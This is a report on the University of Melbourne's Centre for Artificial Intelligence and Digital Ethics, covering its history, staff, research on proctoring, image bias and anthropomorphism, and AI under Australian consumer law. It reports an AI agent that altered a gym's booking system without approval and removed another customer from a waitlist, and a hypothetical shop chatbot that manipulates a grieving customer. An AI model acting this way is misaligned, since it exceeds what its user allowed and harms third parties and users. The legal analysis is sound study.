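# The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics at the University of Melbourne

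## What the Centre is and how it is organised

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) is a research, teaching and policy centre at the University of Melbourne. Its researchers study what happens when businesses, governments, courts, schools and hospitals start using artificial intelligence, and what law and ethics should require of them. Melbourne Law School and the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology founded CAIDE together, and three more faculties are now members: Arts, Education, and Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences. CAIDE has a small office in the Melbourne Connect building in Carlton, but most of the people who do its work hold their posts in the faculties.

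CAIDE defines its mission as exploring the impact, deployment and governance of new technology across society, and its recurring concerns are fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency. Alignment, the technical effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, is not its subject. Some people around the Centre do work on the models themselves. CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* mentions research by the doctoral candidate Damian Curran and colleagues on hallucinated legal information, a problem for lawyers and courts in which a language model invents cases or rules and presents them as real.

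### Founding and funding

CAIDE began in March 2020. According to Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years*, AI was then only starting to move from expert circles into everyday life, and the Centre's task was to help regulation, research and public understanding keep pace. CAIDE's *Annual Report 2020* gives more specific aims. The Centre was to ensure that governments, businesses and other organisations meet high standards of ethics and equity when they use AI, and that Melbourne graduates know enough to take part in the debate.

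The Centre launched as the COVID-19 pandemic began, and much of its first year took place online. It still ran a summer academy for 33 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, taught its first undergraduate subject to 168 students and made three submissions to Commonwealth government inquiries.

The faculties involved in the Centre have changed since then. An older, undated version of CAIDE's *Seed Funding Rules* lists the original funders as Chancellery (the university's central administration) and the faculties of Arts, Science, Engineering and Law. Science is no longer listed. In the rules for its 2026 grant round, CAIDE (2026) names Chancellery and the medical faculty as supporters, with Arts and Education as collaborators.

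In May 2026, CAIDE (2026) invited applications for up to four research grants of at most $20,000 each. Every team had to include someone from engineering, medicine, law or Chancellery. Researchers from Arts and Education could take part only by joining such a team, although the Centre's home page lists both as member faculties.

Outside grants pay for particular projects. The largest in the early years came from the Menzies Foundation, a philanthropic body, which in 2021 began funding the Ninian Stephen Law Program, a four-year project on how lawyers should deal with new technology. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, which represents phone and internet customers, paid for a study of telecommunications companies' chatbots. Unibank, a lender, supported a project on AI and gender bias.

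At the end of 2024 the directors announced that they had secured funding for another five years, without naming the amount or the funder. CAIDE publicly relaunched on 22 April 2026 with a speech by Australia's Chief Scientist, Tony Haymet (2026). He placed it in the national system of AI governance "not as a regulator" but as an institution that helps others think clearly and stay accountable. This description is accurate, since CAIDE can publish, teach, advise and criticise but cannot make or enforce rules.

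Jeannie Paterson, the director, told Melbourne Law School that the Centre had spent its first years on general public literacy about AI and that its work after the renewal would be more targeted. Paterson gave as examples harmful uses such as deepfakes, and constructive uses in justice, mental health and education.

### Who leads it

Paterson, a law professor who specialises in contracts, consumer rights and consumer credit, has led CAIDE from the start, at first as co-director with Tim Miller. Miller is a computer scientist known for work on explainable AI, which aims to let people understand why a system reached a decision. Both still signed the Centre's report for 2021 as co-directors. Miller has since moved to the University of Queensland, but does not say when.

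The change therefore came after December 2021, and the new structure was taking shape in 2024. That year Simon Coghlan became the Centre's first deputy director, and Marc Cheong became associate director and later a second deputy. As of June 2026, CAIDE's *People* page listed Paterson as Director and Coghlan and Cheong as Deputy Directors. Descriptions of Paterson as "co-director" refer to the earlier arrangement.

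Both deputies had worked with the Centre since 2020, when they joined as research fellows. When those contracts ended in late 2021, they took lectureships in the university's computing school and kept working with the Centre. Coghlan is a moral philosopher who also trained as a veterinarian, which helps to explain why an AI ethics centre has a line of research on animals. Cheong combines data science with philosophy and wrote a doctoral thesis on inferring social behaviour from Twitter data.

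The only other staff member listed is Abi Ward, the project coordinator. An advisory board of eight, seven of them from the university, supports the four staff. Six doctoral candidates each work across two faculties, so a thesis may span law and computing.

### Research themes and scale

CAIDE groups its research under five themes:

- AI, Society and the Digital Divide asks who benefits from AI and who misses out. Its main event was an international forum on AI governance, which CAIDE's *AI, Society and the Digital Divide* announced for November 2025 with Tsinghua University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore.
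- AI, Law and Legal Institutions covers courts, legal practice and access to justice. CAIDE's *AI, Law and Legal Institutions* includes a running series of reports, begun in early 2025, on how the legal sector uses generative AI and what policies it has adopted.
- AI, Health and Wellbeing deals with therapy chatbots, mental health apps and the use of patient data to train AI, which was the subject of a panel in September 2025 that CAIDE's *AI, Health and Wellbeing* describes.
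- The Ethics of Interacting with Machines concerns chatbots, AI companions and software agents, and the ways in which they may influence or mislead the people who use them.
- AI and the Future of Education looks at AI in classrooms. The work on CAIDE's *AI and the Future of Education* includes Bingyi Han's research on how students experience AI monitoring, as well as lesson plans and courses for schoolteachers.

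The set of themes is recent and not quite settled. One CAIDE overview refers to six themes for 2025 and 2026, but the grant call of May 2026 names these five. CAIDE's July 2024 brochure, *Demystifying AI and Digital Ethics*, had a different set, including "AI and the philosophers", on consciousness and machine morality. That theme has gone, and law, previously part of a broader governance theme, now has its own. Three other lines of work, on art, animals and Indigenous languages, fall outside the themes. CAIDE's *Research and Policy* describes the work on Indigenous languages as seeking a course between naive acceptance of AI and outright refusal.

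The Centre counted 26 peer-reviewed publications for 2024, up from 11 in 2020, along with 712 students, 60 media interviews, 13 public events and five forums on AI policy. These figures cover a wider network, not just the Centre's office of four. The 2024 research list includes papers by affiliated researchers on subjects as distant as modern cryptography, and the media list includes interviews about the price of bitcoin and of Taylor Swift tickets. To find out what CAIDE itself has argued about AI, readers have to look at individual works and who signed them.

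### Teaching and overseas projects

The student total of 712 is easier to interpret, because it is the sum of enrolments in seven courses. By enrolment, the Centre mostly teaches ethics to future software developers. Some 400 students, more than half the total, took The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which Coghlan taught as part of the master's degree in computer science. Paterson taught AI, Ethics and the Law to another 184 students, all undergraduates, with case studies on facial recognition, deepfakes and automated decisions about jobs, credit and social services. The specialist law subjects were much smaller, with 28 students in New Technology Law and 20 in Regulating AI.

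It also sells short courses to professionals. CAIDE and AVPN, a network of social investors in Asia, have run workshops that train staff of not-for-profit organisations in Australia and New Zealand to teach their colleagues how to use generative AI responsibly.

Grants from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade fund two overseas projects. The first aimed to help lawyers in Vietnam give sound legal and ethical advice on AI and cyber security. The team visited Hanoi three times in 2023, according to CAIDE's *AI and the Peripheries*, and in June 2024 a delegation from the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice came to Melbourne for a three-day workshop. Topics included data protection, deepfakes, Singapore's frameworks for testing AI and the European Union's AI legislation. The visitors were most interested in the "AI value chain", a model that divides an AI system's life into development,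 deployment and use so that a government can decide which stage to regulate.

The second, Project BUILD, concerns AI in digital health care in India. CAIDE's partners on the project are NALSAR, a law university, and the firm Ikigai Law. Together they look for barriers that keep some groups out of the design of health technology, and they draft policy frameworks in response. Ten Indian delegates met researchers and officials in Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra in October 2024 and went home to develop policy recommendations.

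Melbourne Law School, which hosts the Centre, credits the Vietnamese project with strengthening local lawyers' capacity. The Centre's account of the project describes what participants learned about, but not how their advice to clients later changed.

### A separate body: ADM+S

Several people who work with CAIDE also belong to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), so it is easy to credit one centre with the other's work. ADM+S is a separate national centre, set up and supported by the Australian Research Council (ARC), a government agency that funds university research (ADM+S, 2024). The ARC's funding runs from 2020 to 2027, according to ADM+S's *About The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, and the research concentrates on news and media, transport, health care and social services. ADM+S is also far larger than CAIDE,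 and reported 230 members and 211 publications for 2025.

CAIDE and ADM+S overlap through individual researchers. Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker, both of Melbourne Law School, are chief investigators at ADM+S and research collaborators at CAIDE. ADM+S's *Dr Simon Coghlan* lists Coghlan as an affiliate, and a speaker's biography in Victoria Law Foundation's *Algorithm is a dancer* describes Paterson as one too.

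CAIDE and ADM+S work together as separate partners. For example, they jointly held an event on AI in Victoria's courts with the law school and the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The distinction matters when attributing policy positions. Kimberlee Weatherall, of the University of Sydney, led the 2024 submission and consolidated it from contributions by ADM+S researchers at many institutions, so it does not represent CAIDE's position, even if people from Melbourne agreed with it.

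### The legal background

Much of what Paterson and colleagues have written about AI starts from the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer protection statute. The ACL has applied to all sectors of the economy since 2011, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces it with state and territory agencies.

Its best-known rule forbids misleading or deceptive conduct, which is anything a business does in trade that leads people into error or is likely to. Intention does not matter, so an honest mistake can break the rule. A second rule prohibits unconscionable conduct, which is behaviour so harsh or exploitative that it violates accepted standards of commercial conscience. A third prohibits unfair terms in standard-form contracts, which a customer can only accept or refuse.

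The consumer guarantees apply alongside the prohibitions. Goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit the purpose the business sold them for. Suppliers of services must use due care and skill. If a product or service doesn't meet these guarantees, the customer has a right to a remedy such as a repair, replacement or refund, and no contract can take that right away.

None of these rules mentions AI because the ACL is deliberately technology-neutral. It regulates conduct or outcomes, whatever technology a business uses. If a shop wrongly tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, the same prohibition applies whether the claim came from a sales assistant, a brochure or a chatbot. Parliament does not need to define "artificial intelligence" or amend the statute each time a new product appears.

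This approach creates uncertainty because courts must work out how concepts developed for human dealings apply to machines. For example, Paterson and Elise Bant, of the University of Western Australia, asked in a 2026 article whether undue influence, a judge-made doctrine that generally concerns one person's sway over another, can extend to AI companions and assistants. CAIDE's *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines* summarises the article. The alternative is a statute specifically for AI, as in the European Union, with duties that depend on the type of system and its risks. Australian governments have had to decide how far the general law is enough.

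They usually gather views on such questions through public consultation. A department publishes a paper that sets out a problem, asks questions and gives a deadline, and anyone may send a written submission. Officials normally publish the submissions, may hold roundtables, and sometimes issue a second paper with firmer proposals. Ministers then decide whether to act. If they bring a bill to Parliament, a committee may run its own inquiry, with further submissions and public hearings. No one has to follow the advice at any stage.

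Researchers from law and computing, for example, wrote a submission to the federal review of the Privacy Act in CAIDE's name. By the Centre's count, the Attorney-General's discussion paper quoted the submission three times and cited it 37 times. The Centre was then invited to make a second submission. The citations are good evidence that officials read the first submission closely, but not that they adopted its recommendations.

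CAIDE lists four policy submissions for 2021. Paterson is the only named author of one of them, which went to the ACCC's inquiry into digital advertising.

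## Research on the ethics of AI systems

In the Centre's first year, its two co-directors, Paterson and Miller, wrote a paper with Coghlan about software that monitors students while they sit exams at home. All three listed CAIDE as their affiliation, so the paper is closer to a shared view of the leadership than the research on images, machines and animals, which individual members wrote alone or with other colleagues.

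### Exam supervision and proportionality

Under a proportionality test, surveillance is justified only if it advances a legitimate aim, no less intrusive method would work as well, and the intrusion does not outweigh the benefit. Scassa (2022) applied a test of necessity and proportionality to remote exam supervision in universities. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?*, instead work through a list of values, including fairness, privacy and autonomy, but they also weigh benefits against intrusions.

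A student typically installs the software as a program or browser extension and gives it access to the computer's camera and microphone. The student holds up an identity card and may have to turn the camera around the room to show that nobody else is there. During the exam the software can record the screen, block browser tabs and analyse keystrokes. Some products add a machine-learning model, trained on thousands of videos, that raises a "red flag" when it finds behaviour associated with cheating, such as repeated glances away from the screen. A person reviews the flag during the exam or afterwards.

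Coghlan and colleagues take the case for supervision seriously. Cheating is unfair to honest students, and those who know others are getting away with it have to choose between their class ranking and their integrity. Courses lose their value if nobody can trust the results. A university that lets cheating pass also gives the impression that honesty is unimportant. Remote exams also benefit students who live far away, have limited mobility or look after children. Studies disagree on whether students cheat more online, so it is less clear how much cheating the software needs to prevent.

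However, exam-monitoring software also creates a risk of false accusations. It may flag normal behaviour, such as a student muttering, looking to the side or moving differently because of a disability. An invigilator in an exam hall who sees two students talking can warn them on the spot, but a reviewer who watches a recording the next day can only ignore the incident or start a misconduct case. Reviewers may also trust the software too much, and some flags, such as those for quiet voices or slight changes in lighting, are hard to interpret. One company representative advertised accuracy above 95%, but the paper reports that suppliers' websites rarely or never cited rigorous studies.

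Defenders of online exam supervision software point out that invigilators in exam halls watch students too, and nobody objects. The paper argues that the two would be comparable only if an invigilator sat close to one student and stared at them for the whole exam. Online, the supervisor may be a stranger on the other side of the world who can pause and replay a video of the student in a bedroom, and the student cannot check what that person does with it.

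The paper takes no firm position for or against the software. It accepts that some forms may be justified, and asks universities to choose functions carefully, explain them to students and provide a way to contest accusations. It argues that real consent would mean a student could refuse and have a human invigilator instead, but concedes that a university may find this unmanageable. CapRadio's *California colleges still use remote proctoring despite court decision* (2023) describes a similar rule at Chico State, under which students must be able to opt out and lecturers must be ready to offer another form of assessment.

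Later research has strengthened the worry about bias, which in 2020 rested largely on inference from other uses of AI. *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 357 students in four courses, in which the software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often than their lighter-skinned peers. It also reports a similar result from *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Shaanan Cohney, a computer security researcher who works with CAIDE.

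Cohney also worked on a study of how institutions choose this software, which matters because the 2020 paper leaves the weighing to them. *It's been Lovely Watching you* (Shioji, Meliksetyan and colleagues, 2025) found that universities often lack the technical expertise or oversight to buy it well, according to the summary by Hutchinson and colleagues. The resulting systems had weak encryption, poor access controls and too little openness about how long the supplier keeps data. This is a serious problem for any approach based on balancing, because a university can't judge how intrusive the recordings are if it doesn't know who can open them.

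Some institutions have reconsidered online proctoring software. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* gives falling use, rising licence costs and harm to students' learning experience as reasons not to provide it across the campus, although the business school chose to keep it.

Coghlan and colleagues argued in 2020 that how serious a loss of privacy is depends partly on how the person feels about exposure, and that concerns about exam-supervision software weigh more heavily where more students and staff object. In a 2020 survey of 102 people who had taken supervised exams, 41% saw a sensible trade-off between privacy and exam integrity. When Hutchinson and colleagues repeated the survey with 127 people, 77% did. This change in attitudes is a difficult case for the 2020 argument, which implies that equally intrusive software would now need less justification.

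That conclusion is sound if people have learned that the software is harmless, but not if they have given up objecting. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect a mixture of convenience and resignation. In the first sample, 72% of people were aged 18 to 24, against about 8% in the second, so part of the shift may be due to who answered. Whatever the explanation, acceptance doesn't show whether a milder method, such as a different kind of assessment, would have worked.

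Members of the Centre have also studied related questions in mental health care. CAIDE lists a 2024 paper by Simon D'Alfonso, Coghlan and others on the ethics of digital phenotyping, which means inferring a person's mental state from phone and wearable device data, such as movement or sleep. This monitoring is easier to justify than exam surveillance because the person being monitored stands to benefit. But a phone can collect data all day for months, whereas an exam lasts a few hours, and a patient in crisis may be less able to consent. CAIDE also lists a 2023 report on mental health apps. A smaller project by the doctoral candidate Xanthe Lowe-Brown examined whether people would accept music streaming add-ons that help them regulate their emotions.

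### Gender and race in generated images

An image generator is biased if it systematically shows some groups in certain roles and leaves others out. The usual test is to enter a prompt that names an occupation but no gender or race, generate a batch of images and count how often each group appears.

*Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images* (Cheong, Abedin and colleagues, 2024) examined a small, freely available image generator that became popular in 2022. The generator showed dozens of occupations as entirely male or entirely female. Pilots, builders and plumbers, for example, were all men. It also showed most occupations as mainly or wholly white. The study confirmed and detailed biases that the generator's creators had already warned of in its model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. A companion paper by Mark Alfano, Cheong and two others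 examined religion in DALL-E's images, focusing on "exnomination", in which a dominant group goes unnamed because people treat it as the norm.

DALL-E Mini drew faces badly, which limits what researchers can measure from them. *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) put a notable share of the model's images of people in an "uncertain" category. Within that category, gender was unreadable in 80% of images and race in 66%. Any gender or race percentage for this model therefore depends on how the researchers treated the faces they couldn't classify. An all-male result across many images of plumbers is harder to attribute to poor image quality, since blurred faces alone wouldn't make every readable face male.

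These findings are now dated, since newer generators draw clear faces and several no longer show the same gender imbalance. *BAFIS* (2026) used face-recognition software to classify images from several models and found an even gender split for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. Ethnic bias persisted and was stronger with German prompts than with English ones. Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people classify 2,800 images from DALL-E 3 and found that some prompts were still disproportionately tied to a race or gender.

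The two results for DALL-E 3 are compatible. A generator that made every pilot a man and every nurse a woman could still produce equal numbers of men and women overall, so an average across prompts can hide the stereotyping that Cheong and colleagues looked for.

Measuring gender bias in generated images requires a benchmark, which is hard to choose for scientists. About 30% of researchers are women, according to *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), which examines whether DALL-E now over-corrects. A set of images in which half the scientists are women treats the sexes equally but misrepresents the profession, while a set in which 30% are women is accurate but repeats an imbalance that many people want to change. Neither benchmark is simply correct, and researchers have to state which one they use. The DALL-E Mini result for builders is unusual because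 it fails both benchmarks, since most real builders are men, but not all.

Counting how many images show people from a given group also misses biases in how those people are portrayed. For *Imagining the Far East* (2025), East Asian users assessed images of East Asian women from three generators. Overt racial stereotypes were fairly rare, but users objected to Westernised features, most of all in DALL-E's images, to sexualised depictions from Stable Diffusion, and to misused cultural symbols from Midjourney.

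Audits have since become more systematic. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares earlier audits, including the study by Cheong and colleagues. Its own method varies occupation, place and surname in the prompts and compares the results with demographic data.

### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or behaviour to something that isn't human. Many researchers consider it almost automatic. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), for example, reports that historians, anthropologists and theologians commonly believe people are naturally drawn to it, and adds that people do it even when the interpretation is inaccurate.

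Coghlan questions one version of this view in *Anthropomorphizing Machines* (2024). The target is the claim that people readily form false beliefs that certain machines, including chatbots, have feelings such as sadness, joy or pain. Coghlan agrees that the machines have no such feelings. The dispute is over what people believe, and the argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People talk to human-like machines, and about them, as if the machines had feelings, and often treat them accordingly.
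2. Supporters of the common view take this as evidence that people believe the machines have feelings.
3. People can talk and act in these ways without holding that belief.
4. The talk and behaviour therefore don't establish the belief, and the common view needs better support.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which has plenty of support in everyday life. People swear at printers and cry over characters in novels without being confused about what printers and characters are. Coghlan claims only that researchers have accepted the belief too easily, and does not claim to have proved that it is a myth.

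A defender of the common view can reply that people hold the belief unconsciously. *AnthroScore* (2024) summarises older work in social psychology which found that people treat computers as social actors, for instance by attributing personality to them, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. The defender may say that someone who keeps acting as though a computer had a mind, but denies believing it, is unaware of their own belief.

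Both sides can cite those findings as support. On Coghlan's reading, machines can trigger people's social habits, but what people say they believe is what they really think. The disagreement depends partly on what a belief is. If a steady tendency to act as though something were true is enough, the reply succeeds almost by definition. But if a belief must also guide a person's reasoning, politeness to a chatbot isn't enough evidence of one. Better evidence would be a choice that habit or make-believe can't easily explain, such as giving up a significant sum of money to spare a machine from supposed pain.

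People who sincerely say that a chatbot is conscious are the difficult case for Coghlan's argument. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) finds many assertions in media coverage that AI systems are sentient, often based on the text the systems produce. Not all of these can plausibly be read as figures of speech. Coghlan's argument can allow for some sincere believers, because it concerns a supposed general tendency. Surveys and experiments are needed to estimate how many there are, and the number may change as chatbots become more fluent.

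Telling users that they are talking to an AI corrects a false belief, but it does little for someone who already knows and has become attached anyway. The Centre's later work on AI companions, including Paterson and Bant's article on undue influence, focuses more on this second situation. A companion could strongly influence someone who has never believed that it feels anything. Chatbots that give customers false information are a separate problem, because the error concerns a product or a right rather than the nature of the machine.

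### Harm to animals

Work on AI ethics long paid far more attention to machines than to animals, although few people doubt that a dog or a pig can feel pain. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) identified only five papers in the field that argued for taking animals into account. CAIDE's animal research also covers other new technologies, such as lab-grown meat.

In 2023 Coghlan and the law professor Christine Parker proposed a classification of the ways in which AI can harm animals. It has five categories, which the following examples illustrate:

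- **Intentional harm that society condemns.** A poacher uses a drone with image recognition to find protected wildlife.
- **Intentional harm that society accepts.** A company uses AI to run a factory farm more cheaply, or researchers experiment on animals' brains for ideas about how to design neural networks.
- **Unintended direct harm.** A self-driving car hits an animal because its developers did not train it to react to one.
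- **Unintended indirect harm.** The construction and power supply of data centres damage a habitat.
- **Forgone benefits.** Nobody builds or uses a system that could have detected a disease in time to treat it.

The last category is the easiest to dispute. Harming an animal ordinarily means making it worse off, and a company that never builds a veterinary tool hasn't done that. Without some limit, every helpful product that nobody has invented would count as a harm. The category is more convincing where someone already has a duty of care. A farmer who refuses a cheap and reliable way to detect illness has arguably failed the animals, whether or not "harm" is the best word for it.

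Another objection is that AI often isn't the real cause of the harm. Factory farms existed long before machine learning, and banning the software would leave the cages in place. But a tool can still make a harmful practice cheaper or extend it, and the people who build the tool share some responsibility for that. A different problem is that the line between accepted and condemned harm follows human opinion, and an animal suffers no less when the law permits the cause. The line is still useful to regulators, who can deal with poaching by enforcing existing law but need new rules and public support to change what farms may do.

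A camera system that spots lame pigs early may spare individual animals days of pain, but it may also let one worker oversee many more pigs and so make larger, more crowded farms profitable. The system belongs under accepted intentional harm because of what it does for the farm, but not using it would deny the animals a real benefit. The classification helps an assessor notice both effects but not weigh them. Weighing them depends on facts about farming that a general framework can't supply, above all whether the farm would expand without the cameras.

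Coghlan and Parker returned to the subject in 2024 with "Helping and not Harming Animals with AI", which CAIDE lists among its publications. That October, in an article co-written for *The Conversation*, a news site for academic authors, Coghlan also called for the law to protect animals from AI.

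## Consumer protection and responsibility for AI

Shops must comply with the Australian Consumer Law, whereas universities are free to ignore the advice in the 2020 paper on exam software. Paterson and various co-authors wrote most of the Melbourne work on consumer law described here, so it doesn't commit the Centre as a whole.

In *Consumer protection law and AI*, a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Paterson and Maker (2024) argue that consumer law is probably flexible enough to adapt to AI but needs recalibrating. They reason that consumer law justifies a stronger response where a dealing carries significant risk and the consumer is vulnerable in a relevant way, and they find both conditions in the current and predicted uses of AI.

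How much the law needs adjusting depends on whether the business misled a customer, manipulated one without saying anything false, or supplied something that doesn't work. The Australian Consumer Law treats these as different wrongs, and a business can commit all three through a single chatbot.

### A shop's chatbot

Suppose an electronics shop (the deployer) pays a software firm (the developer) $1,000 a month for a chatbot. A customer asks for a refund on a laptop that died after five months, and the chatbot replies that the shop gives no refunds after 30 days. When the customer mentions a recent bereavement and a fear of losing touch with family, the chatbot uses this to push the customer to buy a new laptop and a paid AI assistant that will transfer the old files. The assistant then destroys half the customer's photographs.

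Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have begun rolling out chatbots built on large language models, although most Australian retailers still use simple menus. Unlike a menu, which can give only prewritten answers, a language model can make up a refund policy.

A laptop that dies after five months probably fails the guarantee of acceptable quality, whatever the shop's own policy, so a shop's chatbot that gives the wrong answer about a refund misleads the customer. The shop is liable even if nobody there knew what the chatbot was telling people. Some businesses told the government that this is harsh because language models are known to hallucinate, and that it might discourage small firms from using AI. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) rejected the argument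 because a business has to make sure its technology is fit for purpose. The ACCC's case against the travel site Trivago is a loose precedent. Trivago had to pay penalties in 2022 because its algorithm produced results that misled consumers.

The shop may be able to recover its loss from the developer. Treasury works through almost the same case. A business that buys goods or services for less than $100,000 generally counts as a consumer, so the shop has its own guarantee that the chatbot is fit for purpose. But the shop must show that the mistake breached that guarantee. A chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong is arguably still fit for purpose, in which case the shop would have to cover the loss itself.

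A notice under the chat window saying that answers may be wrong could help the shop a little, because whether conduct is misleading depends on the overall impression it gives. Treasury advises businesses to make the limits of their AI clear. However, a general warning does little to correct a specific, confident statement about refunds, and it cannot remove the consumer guarantees, as the Australian Treasury (2025) reminded shoppers in December.

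Omissions are harder to deal with than false statements. A chatbot that recommends laptops from the shop's own range doesn't mislead customers merely by failing to mention a cheaper one elsewhere, but it may if the shop has let them expect a comparison across the whole market. Customers have to prove that their expectation was reasonable, which Treasury accepts may be difficult but considers fair.

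**The pressure to buy.** Now assume that everything the chatbot said about the new laptop was true. The ban on misleading conduct is then no help, and the ban on unconscionable conduct has a high threshold. A new prohibition on unfair trading practices will fill much of this gap from 1 July 2027. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) sets out its two parts, both of which a regulator or customer must prove:

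1. The conduct manipulates the consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision.
2. The conduct causes the consumer detriment, or is likely to.

Manipulation here means wrongful interference that changes what people do, against their own interests. It can exploit common biases and need not be dishonest. A chatbot that uses a customer's grief to sell them something fits this definition well. The detriment need not be financial, and wasted time or frustration may be enough. Ordinary sales talk doesn't count, so a chatbot that truthfully says a discount ends on Friday probably isn't manipulative.

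The shop is again the obvious defendant. A developer that designed the chatbot to look for emotional weak points might also be liable, because the ban applies to any person whose conduct in trade is connected with a supply to a consumer. Courts will have to decide how close the connection must be. A disclaimer is almost useless here, because the customer was never deceived.

The customer paid for an AI assistant to move photographs, but it destroyed them. The shop, as supplier, owes a remedy, and the customer has to show only that the assistant malfunctioned, not why. If the failure is major, the customer can cancel and get a refund. If it is minor, the shop can choose to supply the service again, although some people asked Treasury how that would help when the fault lies in the algorithm. A disclaimer does not affect these rights.

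Compensation for the photographs is harder to get, because the customer must prove that the malfunction caused the loss, and the developer holds the evidence. A directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have required courts to presume the causal link in some circumstances. Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needs such a rule.

Whether the developer must share the cost depends partly on whether the assistant is a "good" or a "service", which few customers or shops could work out. A manufacturer at fault for a defective good must reimburse the shop, or the importer must if the manufacturer has no business in Australia. The ACL lists computer software as a good, and a court confirmed in a case against the games company Valve that this includes downloaded software. But an assistant that runs on the developer's servers looks more like a service. If it is sold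 in a bundle with the laptop, it might count as part of a good, much as Treasury thinks a security camera with online storage would.

More often, consumers struggle to get the shop to respond at all. In a 2023 survey that Treasury cites, only 23% of consumers resolved their problem directly with the business. The ACCC has pushed for penalties against businesses that fail to provide a remedy they owe and manufacturers that fail to reimburse the shop.

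### Financial advice and deepfake fraud

Much of this would change if the chatbot sold insurance instead of laptops, because financial products and services have their own version of these consumer protections, in the statute that governs the corporate regulator ASIC. Automated financial advice, on which Paterson has written with Miller and Henrietta Lyons, therefore falls largely outside the Treasury review and outside the new ban on unfair trading. Automated advice that misleads a client is still illegal. It is harder to take legal action over advice that steers a client towards a poor product without making false statements, though other duties on financial firms may apply.

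Deepfake fraud is a harder case for consumer law. CAIDE lists *Demystifying Generative AI, Synthetic Content and Fraud* among its policy papers, so this is one of the few subjects in this section on which the Centre has published in its own name. If a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's grandson and asks for $8,000, the caller is plainly in the wrong, but the victim will seldom find out who it was. The developer of the voice software supplied a product that did what its buyer wanted, and the consumer guarantees protect that buyer, who here is the criminal and not the victim.

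That leaves the victim, or one of the companies the scam passed through, to bear the loss. Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, banks, phone companies and some online platforms must work to prevent scams, look out for them, interrupt and respond to those they find, and report them. These duties don't guarantee repayment. If a bank takes every required step and the scam still succeeds, the grandparent might not get the $8,000 back.

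Making banks reimburse scam victims would give the banks a strong reason to hold suspicious transfers, and they can spread the cost over many customers. But the bank often sees only a customer making a payment that the customer insists is genuine. The phone company that carried the call, or the platform that ran a fake advertisement, may have had a better chance to stop the scam. Better deepfakes weaken the argument that victims should have been more careful, because careful people can no longer rely on recognising a voice.

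### AI agents and undue influence

An AI agent acts on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions, so it can harm people who never dealt with it. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The government's cyber security agency said the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

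Paterson commented on what was apparently the same incident. AInauten News' *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause* (2026), a summary of an article in *The Guardian*, quotes Paterson as saying the law is clear that people who deploy an agent are responsible for the harm it does to others. They may not have intended the harm, but it was foreseeable.

For a business, this is close to the position under the ACL, where the shop is responsible for its chatbot. The ACL is harder to apply to the gym case, because its main prohibitions cover conduct in trade or commerce, and someone booking an exercise class isn't trading. Foreseeability belongs to the general law of negligence, which usually compensates injury or damage, and a lost place on a waiting list may be too slight to count as either. So the person who lost the place may have no practical claim, even though it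 is clear who is responsible under Paterson's principle.

How much an owner has to foresee is also debatable. Hardly anyone would predict that a booking assistant would push a stranger off a list, but ASD had already warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective. As that risk becomes more widely known, a deployer's claim to have been surprised becomes less convincing.

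AI agents and companions can also harm their own users, a danger that Paterson and Bant (2026) address in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*. The doctrine of undue influence lets a court undo a transaction, but an AI system is an odd fit for the dominating party because it isn't sentient and doesn't understand the human-set purposes it pursues.

One way around the difficulty is to attribute the influence to the company. A firm that builds an AI companion to keep lonely users paying chose that purpose and profits from it. The firm may reply that it asked only for more engagement and that the system found the tactic by itself. The strength of this reply depends on the doctrine's purpose. If the doctrine exists to protect the person under influence, it matters less where the tactic came from.

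A similar problem arises wherever liability depends on what a company knew or intended. Courts look at the knowledge and intentions of its directors, employees and agents, in the older legal sense of people or firms authorised to act for it. When software makes the decision, there may be no person whose knowledge or intentions a court can examine. Treasury found no evidence that the current rules are failing but accepted that they may need to be reconsidered because of agentic AI.

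### The Treasury review

Treasury opened its review in October 2024 and published its final report a year later. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law consultation* page counts 53 submissions but displays none of them, so it doesn't show whether Paterson or the Centre made one. The report has six findings:

1. The ACL's general principles are well adapted to the risks of AI products.
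2. The unclear line between goods and services is an obstacle. Amending the definition of "goods" and updating official guidance could reduce it.
3. The rules on remedies and liability are appropriate, but the definition of "manufacturer" could be clearer.
4. Manufacturers' defences are broadly appropriate, but may need technical changes for products that the manufacturer still controls after the sale.
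5. AI gives no reason to change the ACCC's powers.
6. Australians have protections similar to those in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and in some cases better ones.

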